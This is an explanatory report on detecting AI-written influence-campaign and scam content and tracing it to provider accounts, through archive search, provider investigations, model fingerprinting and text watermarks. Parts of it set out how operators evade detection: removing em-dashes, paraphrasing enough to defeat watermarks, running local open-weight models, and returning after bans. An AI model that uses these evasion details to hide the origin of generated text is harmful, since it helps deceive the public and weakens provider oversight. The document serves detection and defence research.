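After the competition, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, tried a different way of ranking the candidates. They measured how much easier a text becomes to predict for a language model that has just read the possible source. For a suspicious text $P$ and a candidate source $S$, the gain is:

$$D=\ln p(P\mid S)-\ln p(P)$$

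The gain is a sum over the words in the text. Suppose the model gives "forty" a probability of 0.1% at its place in the tram comment, but 20% when the firm's output is in its context. That word adds ln(200), or about 5.3. A common word such as "a" might go from 30% to 33% and add only about 0.1. Since many small gains from ordinary words can obscure the few large ones, the researchers can average only the largest gains.

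Reordering the top 1,000 candidates from an ordinary search by this measure raised nDCG@10 from 0.768 to 0.832. With a weaker initial ranking, nDCG@10 rose from 0.686 to 0.814. Both tests used the same 200 fake papers and a collection of 86,822 candidates.

Guo and colleagues also tested for false positives and found that similarity alone produces many. On pairs of scientific documents from the 2025 competition, a threshold on embedding similarity caught 95% of the pairs with reuse but also wrongly flagged 66% of those without. BM25 caught the same share and wrongly flagged 76%. The new measure caught 97% and wrongly flagged about 20%, which is much better but still far too high for accusing anyone.

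The researchers then took pairs of news articles about the same event and treated them as independently written. BM25 flagged 71% of the pairs, and the average gain flagged 63%. A classifier based on how the gains were distributed across the words flagged two of 1,600 pairs (0.125%). It was trained on 6,400 other pairs from the same collection, so it might do worse on tram comments. The test also contained no known copies, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly.

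Of these tests, the news test is the closest to the tram problem, because residents writing about the same council decision are like reporters covering the same event. A provider would want to run the same kind of check on local comments written before the campaign began.

None of these tests matches a provider's real scale. The PAN collection holds 100,000 documents. *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, by Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), describes using embeddings to search for the sources of machine-reworded science papers, but its document test uses only 50 pairs. The largest archive, from 2023, holds 15 million outputs, and Krishna and colleagues expected that only a provider, with its private records, could test on billions.

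### Words or embeddings

In the 2023 test and the PAN baselines, BM25, a plain word index, beat embeddings. Paraphrasing changes common words more often than names, technical terms and figures, and BM25 gives the rarer words the most weight. The PAN organisers had noticed that language models seldom change numbers when rewriting text. Matching numbers alone worked poorly, but "forty million" and "Harbour Street" would still help a word index find the tram paraphrase.

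BM25's advantage depends on how many rare words the text contains. Scientific papers are full of specialist vocabulary, but a comment such as "they never asked us and now we'll pay for it" has no rare words. Embeddings can also do better when they cover shorter passages. In Guo and colleagues' tests, one embedding model scored 0.448 when it represented each suspicious paper as a whole and 0.624 when it searched piece by piece, while BM25 improved only from 0.496 to 0.505.

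Most of the better PAN systems used both methods, and a provider probably should too, but it needs to combine them carefully. ENGsTF added a slower model that reads the query and the candidate together. The team's score fell from 0.613 to 0.491 when it replaced the original ranking with this model's, but rose from 0.613 to 0.642 when it blended the two.

### How long a passage to search for

JLP tried queries ranging from one sentence to the whole paper, and single sentences worked best. In the 2023 result, by contrast, queries of 20 tokens usually failed. Short queries worked for JLP because it added up the results for the many sentences in a fake paper. This isn't possible when the text is a single sentence, as a comment on a newspaper's website may be.

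The provider should therefore split a long text into pieces and search for each one. If the firm's employee pastes two of the model's sentences into a long letter of her own, one embedding of the whole letter will mostly reflect what she wrote. When an output in the archive contains twenty different comments, the provider should also index each comment separately, because a single embedding would blur them together. Krishna and colleagues also recommend storing prompts together with outputs, so that a text built up over several requests is kept whole.

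None of this helps much with a short comment with no related comments to compare it to, and a provider might not treat a match on fewer than about 50 tokens as evidence on its own.

### Combining weak matches

Short comments are more useful when analyzed in groups. Ghosal and colleagues describe a theoretical result for the related problem of telling AI text from human text. If the two differ at all, it is possible to tell them apart with enough samples from the same source. The number of samples needed grows with $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures the difference, so halving the difference requires about four times as many samples.

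Suppose a search finds 40% of the firm's short comments and wrongly matches 5% of residents' comments. One match then means little. An investigator with twenty comments that seem to belong together can count the matches instead:

| Rule | Chance of flagging the firm's comments | Chance of flagging residents' comments |
|---|---|---|
| One comment, which must match | 40% | 5% |
| Twenty comments, at least five of which must match | 95% | 0.3% |

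These figures assume that the matches are independent, which they won't be if all twenty comments quote the same council leaflet. The investigator also needs a reason to group the comments before running the search, because picking out the twenty best matches afterward will always produce an impressive group.

The PAN teams combined evidence in a similar way within each paper. FosuAI counted the search results for each paragraph as votes and favoured sources that turned up for several paragraphs, which contributed to its lead over plain BM25. JLP used reciprocal rank fusion, in which each search gives a candidate points based only on its position in the results. In the common version, the candidate in position $r$ gets $1/(60+r)$ points. A candidate that comes third in ten searches gets 10/63, or 0.159, while one that comes first in one search and appears in no others gets 1/61, or 0.016.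 Ranking high in many searches therefore counts for more than ranking first in only one. Using positions also avoids comparing BM25 scores with cosine similarities, which are on different scales.

### Storage and search cost

The text itself takes up little space. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT produced about a trillion tokens a month in 2023, or 5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. An embedding of 768 four-byte numbers takes about 3 kilobytes, so the embeddings for two billion outputs a month add another 6 terabytes. If the provider splits each output into 20 passages and embeds each one, the embeddings take about 120 terabytes a month.

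Searching 15 million outputs took one second on a processor like a laptop's. From this, the researchers estimated that searching a month of ChatGPT's outputs would take 130 seconds. At that speed, one such machine would need four and a half days to check 3,000 tram comments. Providers have far more computing power and can easily divide the work among machines. They can also use approximate search, which is much faster because it skips most comparisons, but it may miss the closest output. The 2023 tests compared each query with the whole archive, so they don't show how much detection a provider would lose by using approximate search.

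Posting dates can narrow the search. If the comments appeared over three weeks, searching only the outputs from those weeks instead of a full year cuts the archive to about a seventeenth, which reduces computation and chance matches. The provider should include some earlier outputs too, since the firm may have generated its comments well before posting them.

Guo and colleagues' method takes much more computation per comparison because a language model has to read each candidate source along with the suspicious text. Checking 1,000 candidates for each of 3,000 comments would require three million readings. The method makes sense only for a shortlist, after a less demanding search has removed nearly everything else. If the first search misses a source, the second step cannot recover it.

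European rules don't require providers to keep such an archive. The EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, published in June 2026, makes logging optional, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The law firm PLMJ says the code describes logging as more suitable for text than for images or sound, but not sufficient on its own. The code calls for watermarks in free-form text only above 200 tokens, and most of the tram comments would be shorter. To find those, a provider may have only its own records to search, and keeping everyone's outputs for that purpose creates a privacy risk.

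## Tracing published posts back to accounts

A provider can also connect posts to accounts without searching everyone's outputs. In most of the cases OpenAI and Anthropic have published, investigators began with an account that looked suspicious or with posts that someone else had reported. One account may hold a few thousand outputs instead of billions, so chance matches are much rarer, and an investigator can search the public web for the wording of each output.

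### From an account to its posts

In a case it named Fish Food, OpenAI investigated ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. The main user generated batches of short comments in English. Investigators searched for the comments online and found exact copies posted by X and Telegram accounts that had no declared connection to Rybar.

They included the six X posts mentioned earlier, all from a single batch of seven. Six matches are much stronger evidence than one, which might be a coincidence, especially for a short text. Even if each tweet had a 1% chance of matching an unrelated post, the chance of six matches in seven would be about 7 in a trillion, provided the matches were independent. On Telegram, four accounts posted four more comments that the provider's records linked to the same user. Two of these posts quoted the other two, so readers would have seen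 what looked like different people responding to each other.

These matches show where the text came from, but not who runs the accounts that posted it. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the comments got from the ChatGPT user to X and Telegram, and the accounts also seem to have posted material that OpenAI's models didn't write. The user could have run the accounts, sold the comments to the account owners, or given the comments to a distributor.

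The six tweets' view counts also ranged from 57 to over 150,000, a difference OpenAI attributes mainly to the accounts' follower counts. A researcher who collected only widely viewed posts could easily have found one tweet and missed the rest of the batch.

In a second case, Trolling Stone, the accounts defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. At least one published text was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, except that someone had removed the em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI writing. Removing them may make readers less suspicious, but it barely affects a comparison with stored outputs, because matching software usually ignores punctuation.

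The posts also helped to link the ChatGPT accounts to each other. The users were probably in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay, Argentina and Kazakhstan, so they may have shared few technical traces. But their outputs appeared on the same Facebook Pages, and comments from different ChatGPT accounts sometimes appeared under the same article. Similarly, if the tram firm's employees worked from five countries, an investigator could link them through their comments under one newspaper story.

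Investigators need to check whether a text was in the account before it was published. A Russian-speaking user edited an article about Rudnev with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, and it appeared online the next day under the name of a supposedly Spanish-speaking journalist. If the article had been published first, the user might have pasted it in from the web. Even when the edit comes first, it shows only that a draft passed through the account, since the user may have received the draft from someone else.

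Searches for matching text often recover only part of a campaign's output. Anthropic investigated four accounts that produced material for Russian state media and found an exact match on Sputnik Africa's X account. For an article by another user, it found one exact match on Telegram and slightly different headlines at the news agency RIA Novosti. It couldn't determine how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

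In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Software then turned them into audio and video. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but couldn't identify the channels that published the full output. A text search can't find a spoken version unless someone transcribes it first.

### When the prompts describe the campaign

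Some accounts reveal a campaign even though they weren't used to write its posts. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a status report that was clearly about the same operation.

The report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found small numbers of posts with this hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, starting in late October 2025. A YouTube channel posted the same video under this hashtag and later under a more idiomatic version, which led investigators to more accounts. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so comparing their text with model outputs would have found no matches.

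A rare hashtag is useful because few unrelated people would invent the same one, but anyone who sees it can reuse it. The user's other claims are harder to test. OpenAI couldn't prove or disprove all of them, and an employee reporting to superiors has a reason to exaggerate.

According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the people using the Russian accounts that OpenAI banned in October seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI then investigated the campaigns that the accounts mentioned.

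Images can provide leads too. In the Burke Institute case of August 2026, which involved a supposed think tank promoted from Russia, one user generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their posts. This let OpenAI connect the user to channels whose posts it might never have matched to a model output.

### From a tip to an account

Investigators can also start with the posts. OpenAI began its No Bell investigation after a lead from Meta and found a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, used to write about African politics. Some of its output had appeared on Facebook Pages posing as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. OpenAI doesn't explain how it got from the lead to the account.

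Investigators then traced the account's long articles to African news websites, where many had appeared under the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that he existed. Neither company could easily have traced the whole operation alone, because Meta could see who managed the Pages and OpenAI could see who generated the articles.

A tip can help identify an account even if it includes no published text. In 2025, OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that, according to public reporting, had sent phishing messages. Looking up an address is much simpler than searching for a paraphrase, and a match is stronger evidence unless someone has stolen the address or falsified the sender.

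Scams are harder to trace from outside because most of the conversation is private. In one 2025 case, an OpenAI investigator happened to receive a scam text message and then WhatsApp messages, which revealed a group chat where an "investment expert" and several apparent investors discussed their success. OpenAI's records showed that the scammers had translated the entire conversation from Chinese in a single block.

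The provider usually sees only the scammers' side of such conversations. In Date Bait, a romance scam probably run from Cambodia, the scammers publicly advertised a fake dating service and then moved their targets to Telegram. Their ChatGPT inputs suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

### When shared material isn't enough

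The evidence for some connections was much weaker in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI had banned a group of accounts, probably in China, that generated comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs. An X account that posted one of the cartoons had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, which accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had already shared.

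OpenAI considered this overlap too weak to prove a connection. Anyone can save an image from X and post it again. The overlap could mean that one operator ran both campaigns, that two contractors received the same material, or that someone liked the picture and reposted it.

The company was more confident about a link to another set of X accounts, which had falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts' posts seemed to come from OpenAI's models, but some of the accounts reposted a text that one of the banned users had generated. Accounts from both sets also quoted the same tweet by an unrelated person within a few hours of each other.

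OpenAI then checked every account that had quoted that tweet, and all of them appeared fake. This makes the coincidence much stronger evidence than the images, because two more accounts quoting the tweet would mean very little if hundreds of ordinary people had quoted it too. The weakest part is how OpenAI identified the accounts as fake. It mentions that they were new, had few or no followers and had posted little, which could also be true of someone who had just joined X. However, X appears to have suspended all of them independently, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that they were probably part of one operation.

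### What outsiders can find

Researchers without a provider's records can build a graph like the provider's from public actions, such as sharing a link, reposting a message or publishing the same text. This graph, called a coordination network, connects accounts that did the same thing, often within a limited time.

As with technical traces, rare actions should count for more than common ones. Suppose researchers study 10,000 accounts and weight shared links the way BM25 weights words. An article about the tram that 5,000 accounts shared adds 0.7 to the similarity of any two of those accounts. A blog post that only five accounts shared adds 7.6, about eleven times as much.

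To decide which lines to keep, researchers can shuffle the data so that each account still shares the same number of links and each link is still shared by the same number of accounts. Pairs of accounts that are more similar than almost any pair in the shuffled data are worth examining. But as with Khilar's queries, ordinary groups such as a residents' association will also stand out, so researchers still have to check what each group has in common.

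Using several kinds of traces helps when a campaign varies its message. Anthropic exposed a network of about 70 fake news sites and traced it to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operation sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A search for accounts that shared an opinion could have put these sites in opposing groups.

Other evidence linked the sites to one another. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operator had registered their domains within a ten-week period, and all the sites used the same hosting setup. More than 250 X accounts commented on the articles, and most of those accounts were created in June and July 2025. Outsiders could have seen the publication times and many of the account creation dates, but connecting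 the sites to a Claude account required Anthropic's records.

Scam websites leave similar traces. The operator in OpenAI's False Witness case invented at least six law firms that offered to recover victims' money, and sometimes listed the same "attorneys" at several of them. Anyone comparing the staff pages could have linked the firms without knowing which model wrote the pages.

### Identifying the model from the text

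Outsiders can also try to work out which model wrote a post. Models differ in word choice, sentence structure and formatting, and these differences form a fingerprint. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) measures how much of this fingerprint survives when someone changes the text.

Researchers collected answers from eight models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to the same 799 prompts. They trained a simple statistical classifier to recognise each model from layout, grammar, wording and embeddings. They then tested it on answers to prompts not used in training, altering the answers in several ways. One alteration, stripping, removed words from the beginning and end of a text, along with all formatting, capital letters, punctuation and emoji.

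| Version of the text | Correct model identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% |
| About a third of the sentences paraphrased | 77.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 71.9% |
| Stripped | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased, then stripped | 55.9% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% |

The fingerprint survives paraphrasing surprisingly well, but most of these answers were longer than a typical comment. With only 50 words of the paraphrased and stripped text, accuracy fell to between 22% and 27%, and the tram sentence is shorter still, at 21 words. A language model did the paraphrasing, so the results don't show how much of the fingerprint would remain after a person rewrote the text.

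The type of request matters even more. When Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on other sets of prompts, it identified the source of 95% of texts that argued a case or gave advice, but only 36% of those that rewrote existing material. This is a serious limitation because many operators ask models to translate or edit text they already have. Related models were also hard to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy was 61% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

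The classifier also had to choose one of the eight models, so it would name a model even for a comment that a resident wrote themselves. Because the test included no human writing, it doesn't provide a false positive rate for such comments. The researchers warn against using the classifier on its own to make decisions about individuals.

Errors matter less when an investigator has many texts. Suppose one model wrote 200 comments and the classifier is right about 25% of them. It would assign about 50 to the correct model and, if the errors were spread evenly, about 21 to each of the other seven, so the correct model would almost certainly come first. In practice, the errors might favour a closely related model, or the true source might not be among the eight candidates.

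### Why the model doesn't identify the operator

Even a perfect classifier would reveal little about who runs a campaign. Suppose 40% of AI-written comments about the tram come from one popular model. If an investigator knows that the firm used that model for one comment, learning that the same model wrote a second comment multiplies the odds that they share an operator by at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. In the earlier example, a shared payment token multiplied the odds by 100,000.

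The use of different models is also weak evidence that two posts have different operators. The user in the No Bell case wrote articles with ChatGPT but also asked it for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and once asked it to modify a picture that seemed to come from Gemini. An investigator who sorted the campaign's material by model would have separated one user's work into two groups.

Model attribution is more useful for deciding which company to ask. If 200 suspicious comments appear to come from Claude, Anthropic may have the account records to check this. It would still need to match the comments to particular outputs.

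### When several providers hold the evidence

A campaign that uses several models leaves part of the evidence with each provider. Anthropic describes an extreme example, a Chinese app studio it calls GTG-15001, which ran more than 20 dating apps. The apps claimed all their members were human, but about three in four profiles were AI characters. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 characters talked to at least 25,000 people.

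Claude wrote the characters' messages, about 2.36 million in those two weeks. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media so the apps would seem genuine. When these workers chatted, a smaller model from another provider suggested three replies and the worker picked one. A third model edited the profile pictures.

A user's chat history could therefore contain some lines from Claude and others that a worker had chosen from another model's suggestions. Anthropic could match only the lines from Claude to its records. The company that supplied the image model would have seen requests for portraits but none of the conversations.

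Even Anthropic, which had most of the text, couldn't recognise the fraud from a single conversation. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no exchange showed how the studio charged users or what it had told them. Anthropic had to combine the conversations with outside evidence, and then passed the relevant details to the other AI companies.

### When there is no provider

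Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. They don't need an account with the company that made it, so the company receives no prompts, outputs or payment details. A classifier might identify the model that generated a post, but the company would have no customer records to search.

The user behind the Takaichi status report claimed that teams in one Chinese province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. If the claim is true, OpenAI learned about that work only because someone used ChatGPT to edit reports about it. If an operator had also written its reports with a local model, OpenAI would have had nothing to find.

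Investigators can still study the posting accounts, websites and payments, which may lead them to the operator without showing which model it used. If local models become more common in these campaigns, social platforms will hold more of the evidence and AI companies less.

People also write much of the material themselves, and text that never passed through a model can't be matched to a model's output. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI's models had written social media posts promoting the site, but not the articles.

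*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Latin America. A research centre that Russian operatives appeared to control recruited local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These recruits seem to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves. A provider that searched its archive for these studies would find nothing, and a match on an employee's own ChatGPT account could implicate someone who acted in good faith.

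### Sharing leads

Companies typically pass leads to one another by sharing indicators, which are details such as domains, network addresses and account names that the recipient can look up in its own records. The recipient can then investigate without seeing the sender's customer conversations.

| Lead | Result |
|---|---|
| Meta to OpenAI | OpenAI banned the No Bell account, and Meta banned the Facebook Pages |
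| OpenAI to Anthropic | Anthropic removed an account that wrote Kenyan political posts in batches of 50 |
| The research group All Eyes on Wagner to Anthropic | Anthropic removed an account that produced pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic |
| Anthropic's public report to OpenAI | OpenAI recognised an actor it had banned in 2024 |
| Anthropic to other AI companies, Apple and Google | The companies received details of the dating-app network; Anthropic doesn't report what each one did |

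The Kenyan case shows why leads are useful after a ban. Anthropic started its investigation when OpenAI reported that a banned operator had returned to OpenAI's platform. Without the tip, Anthropic would have had to recognise the campaign from requests that looked much like marketing work, because the operator used an identical template to promote shops.

It is harder to tell how much these efforts reduce misuse overall. In 2025, OpenAI found that Stop News, a Russian operation it had exposed a year earlier, was active again but generating far fewer images. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, had observed the same decline after reports by Meta and OpenAI, though the timing alone doesn't prove the reports caused it. The operators also seemed to be making videos with other companies' tools, so some of their work may have moved to services OpenAI can't monitor.

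Some operators return quickly after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virus researchers in unsupported countries access to its models. Anthropic also worked with partners to take down the relay networks and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator regained access within days.

### The campaigns nobody caught

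All these cases come from investigations that succeeded, so they can't show how often tracing works. OpenAI reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. That would be about 80% of the total if 50 networks were using its models, or about 1% if 4,000 were, and the published cases are consistent with either figure.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical of misuse. Published campaigns may overrepresent operators who reused text, described their plans in prompts or attracted a tip. Many published campaigns reached few real people, but undetected ones may have reached more.

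Biologists sometimes estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two independent catches, and the same method could be applied to campaigns. If one company found 40 campaigns, another found 30 and three appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 3, or 400. But the method assumes that the lists are independent and that every campaign could appear on both, and neither assumption holds here. Shared leads put more campaigns on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, while campaigns that use only one company's models can't appear on both, which makes it too high.

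A provider could get a more reliable figure by hiring testers to run harmless campaigns without telling its investigators. It would then know how many campaigns there were to find, as the researchers did when they planted campaigns among real Telegram messages. The figure would apply only to campaigns like the testers', but it would account for the campaigns investigators missed.

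## Watermarks as an alternative

A provider can't search its archive for output it didn't keep, or follow a lead until somebody notices the campaign. A watermark puts the evidence in the text itself, so the provider can use its secret key to check a comment on the newspaper's website without a record of who generated what.

### Counting favoured words

The best-known design, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, works on tokens. For each new token, the software does the following:

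1. It combines the secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to pick a quarter of the vocabulary. These are the favoured tokens for that position. The same key and the same preceding token always produce the same list.
2. It gives the favoured tokens more weight. If they hold 25% of the probability, multiplying their weight by 4.5 raises their share to 60%.
3. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

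To test a text, the detector rebuilds the list for every position and counts how many tokens are on it. Someone who never used the model should hit the list about a quarter of the time. The z-score measures how far the count exceeds that:

$$z=\frac{k-\gamma n}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of favoured tokens, $n$ is the length of the text and $\gamma$ is the favoured share of the vocabulary. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. If a quarter of the vocabulary is favoured, a 200-token text would contain an average of 50 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1.

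| Text | Tokens | Favoured | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered output | 200 | 120 | 50 | 11.4 |
| Paraphrase | 200 | 70 | 50 | 3.3 |
| Longer paraphrase, same share favoured | 400 | 140 | 100 | 4.6 |

A threshold of 4 would flag about one unmarked text in 30,000 by chance. In both paraphrases, 35% of the tokens are favoured, but only the longer one exceeds the threshold. This is because doubling the length doubles the excess of favoured tokens while multiplying the chance variation by only 1.4.

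The calculation treats every token as a separate draw. A slogan that appears ten times would count ten times, so detectors usually count each distinct pair of adjacent tokens only once.

### The marks that providers use

Google's SynthID-Text leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but alters how the software randomly picks each token. It draws several candidate tokens according to those probabilities, then uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a set of scores. The candidates compete in a knockout tournament, where the higher score wins each round, and the winner goes into the text. Tokens with a very low probability almost never enter the tournament. The detector looks for text whose tokens have unusually high scores.

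Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) cites Google's test on part of Gemini's traffic, which found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

OpenAI's method, textGrain, combines favoured lists with an older method, Gumbel-max, in which the key and the preceding tokens fully determine the next token. Gumbel-max tends to produce repetitive text because the same context leads to the same token. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), textGrain reduces this repetition by keeping a set amount of ordinary randomness in each choice, which also weakens the signal.

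*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its watermark detector. With a target of 1% false positives, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

Much of that drop comes from how the watermarks use context. Both textGrain and SynthID-Text score each token using the four before it, so a token keeps its score only if all five survive. If the changes fall at random places, all five survive $0.75^5$, or 24%, of the time. With one preceding token, as in the favoured-word example, the figure would be $0.75^2$, or 56%. Providers have good reason to accept the loss because longer contexts make false positives more predictable.

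No watermark can survive unlimited rewriting. Ghosal and colleagues describe a limit that applies to every design:

$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{paraphrase})\le P(\text{flag}\mid\text{human text})+TV$$

$TV$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference any test can achieve between the share of paraphrases it flags and the share of human texts it flags. If $TV$ is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of paraphrases. Khilar's limit on campaigns that behave like ordinary users rests on the same reasoning. $TV$ is usually larger for longer texts, so the limit on detection matters most for single comments.

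### False positives with a fixed key

The figure of one in 30,000 is an average over all the keys a provider might draw, but a provider draws one key and applies it to everything. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of key matters by trying 1,000 keys on unmarked texts from twelve collections, usually 10,000 texts in each. They set the detectors to flag 1% of unmarked texts and called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5%.

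In the favoured-word design, 14.7% of keys were bad on the worst collection, even though the average over all keys stayed below 1%. This happens because some word pairs are common in ordinary language. If a key's list for "the" happens to include many common nouns, the key will produce high counts in nearly everyone's writing. A particular run of four tokens recurs much less often than a common word pair, so only 4.5% of textGrain keys were bad on its worst collection. Computer code is repetitive enough to cause the same problem even with longer contexts.

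SynthID-Text's main detector has no formula for the scores expected by chance, so its threshold has to be set using a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues used a sample of web pages, no key was bad on other pages from the same collection, but all 1,000 keys were bad on Python code, where the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples. A threshold based on news articles might likewise fail on angry comments about a tram.

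The researchers couldn't confirm that Google uses this detector, and they had to rebuild OpenAI's from its technical report. Their figures therefore show how the published methods perform, and the companies' own versions may do better or worse.

A stricter threshold solves the problem for designs that do have a formula. If the average false positive rate over all keys is 0.0025%, at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%, because a larger share would push the average above 0.0025%. With this threshold, Dao and colleagues found no bad keys in any collection. On marked texts of 1,000 tokens, the favoured-word detector caught 99.3%, down from 99.8%, and textGrain stayed at 99.9%. The loss is larger for shorter passages.

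### Marking the meaning of sentences

Some researchers mark the meaning of a text instead of its words so that the watermark survives paraphrasing. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and the software keeps the one whose embedding best fits a secret pattern. A reworded sentence has a similar embedding, so it may still fit the pattern.

*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, May 2026) presents a watermark whose key is a long string of bits. The software compares a sentence's embedding with eight secret directions and records a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on which side the embedding falls. It chooses from 64 candidate sentences, keeping one whose eight bits best match the next eight in the key.

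Earlier designs derived each sentence's pattern from the sentence before it, so splitting or merging one sentence could disrupt the patterns of neighbouring sentences too. AliMark's detector tries possible splits and merges, then aligns the text's bits with the key, allowing for gaps.

SemField, from October 2026, uses a single secret direction. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, add up the embeddings of all the sentences so far and measure how strongly the total points along that direction:

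$$Z=\frac{\omega\cdot A}{\|A\|}$$

Here $\omega$ is the secret direction and $A$ is the sum of the embeddings. The software keeps whichever of 64 candidate sentences raises $Z$ most. For unrelated text, $Z$ behaves like an ordinary z-score. Shuffling the sentences doesn't change the sum, so it doesn't affect detection. In a variant called SemField-PL, the first sentence determines whether the text should point along the secret direction or against it.

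The columns below come from different set-ups and don't show which method is better.

| | AliMark | SemField-PL |
|---|---|---|
| Models that wrote the texts | OPT-1.3B, Qwen3-1.7B | OPT-1.3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B |
| Source of the prompts | Book and web collections, 500 texts each | 500 news articles |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Detected, unaltered | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Detected after DIPPER, which paraphrases whole passages | 37–56% | 83–86% |
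| Detected after a language model's rewrite | 29–60% (GPT-3.5) | 66–76% (Qwen3.8-27B) |

Both groups also tested the favoured-word design, and their results show how much the set-ups differ. Both used text from OPT-1.3B and reworded it sentence by sentence with the paraphraser Pegasus. Li and colleagues then detected 1.0% of their web texts, while Gumma and colleagues detected 72.4% of their news texts.

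Results from within one set-up are more informative. After the full rewrite of Qwen3-1.7B's texts, Gumma and colleagues detected 11% with SynthID-Text, 37% with AliMark and 76% with SemField-PL. This is good evidence that sentence marks survive rewriting better than token marks. SemField-PL's lead over AliMark is less certain, since SemField's developers ran the comparison. All these models are far smaller than the ones providers sell, and the SemField tests covered only English.

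Writing 64 candidates for each sentence also takes far more computation. SemField-PL's average detection rate across unaltered and paraphrased texts was 4% with two candidates and 90% with 64. Making the candidates more varied raised detection after a full rewrite from 66% to 92% on one model. But it also increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, fivefold and could make some sentences awkward. A provider would need a strong reason to accept either the extra computation or the possible loss of quality on every request.

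### From the model to the account

An ordinary watermark uses the same key for every customer, so it identifies the model but not the account. Anthropic says nobody can trace Claude's watermark to a person, an organisation or a chat.

A watermark test can still help the provider decide which comments to look for first in its archive. A negative result shouldn't end the search, because a paraphrase can lose its watermark and still resemble a stored output, as the 2023 comparison with retrieval showed.

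A user-specific watermark gives each account its own key. The provider then tests the comment against every key and looks for one that produces a high score. The computation is manageable, but running so many tests raises the chance of a false match.

At the threshold of 4, each unrelated key has a one-in-30,000 chance of passing, so a provider with a million accounts would make about 30 false accusations per text. Limiting the risk of even one false accusation to 1% requires an error rate of one in 100 million per key, which means a threshold of about 5.6. The last column below gives the length at which a typical paraphrase, with 35% of its tokens favoured, reaches the threshold.

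| Keys tested | Threshold for a 1% overall risk | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 100 |
| 40 | 3.5 | 230 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 590 |
| 40,000,000 | 6.2 | 730 |

An unaltered 200-token text scores 11.4, which would easily identify the tram firm's account. Its paraphrase scores only 3.3, and more than 500 of the million unrelated keys would score higher by chance. The 400-token paraphrase scores 4.6, which is still too low to identify the account in a search that large. It would easily be enough if other evidence had already narrowed the search to forty accounts.

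These thresholds assume that chance scores follow a normal curve, which underestimates rare events in short texts. At 200 tokens, an unrelated key reaches a score of 5.6 about five times as often as the curve predicts, so the overall risk would be about 5% instead of 1%. The provider can avoid this error by calculating exact binomial probabilities, as Dao and colleagues did for the favoured-word design.

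Giving each customer a separate key also means that some could happen to receive keys that flag too much ordinary writing, which would raise their risk of being falsely accused. If 1% of a million keys had this flaw, 10,000 customers would face that higher risk.

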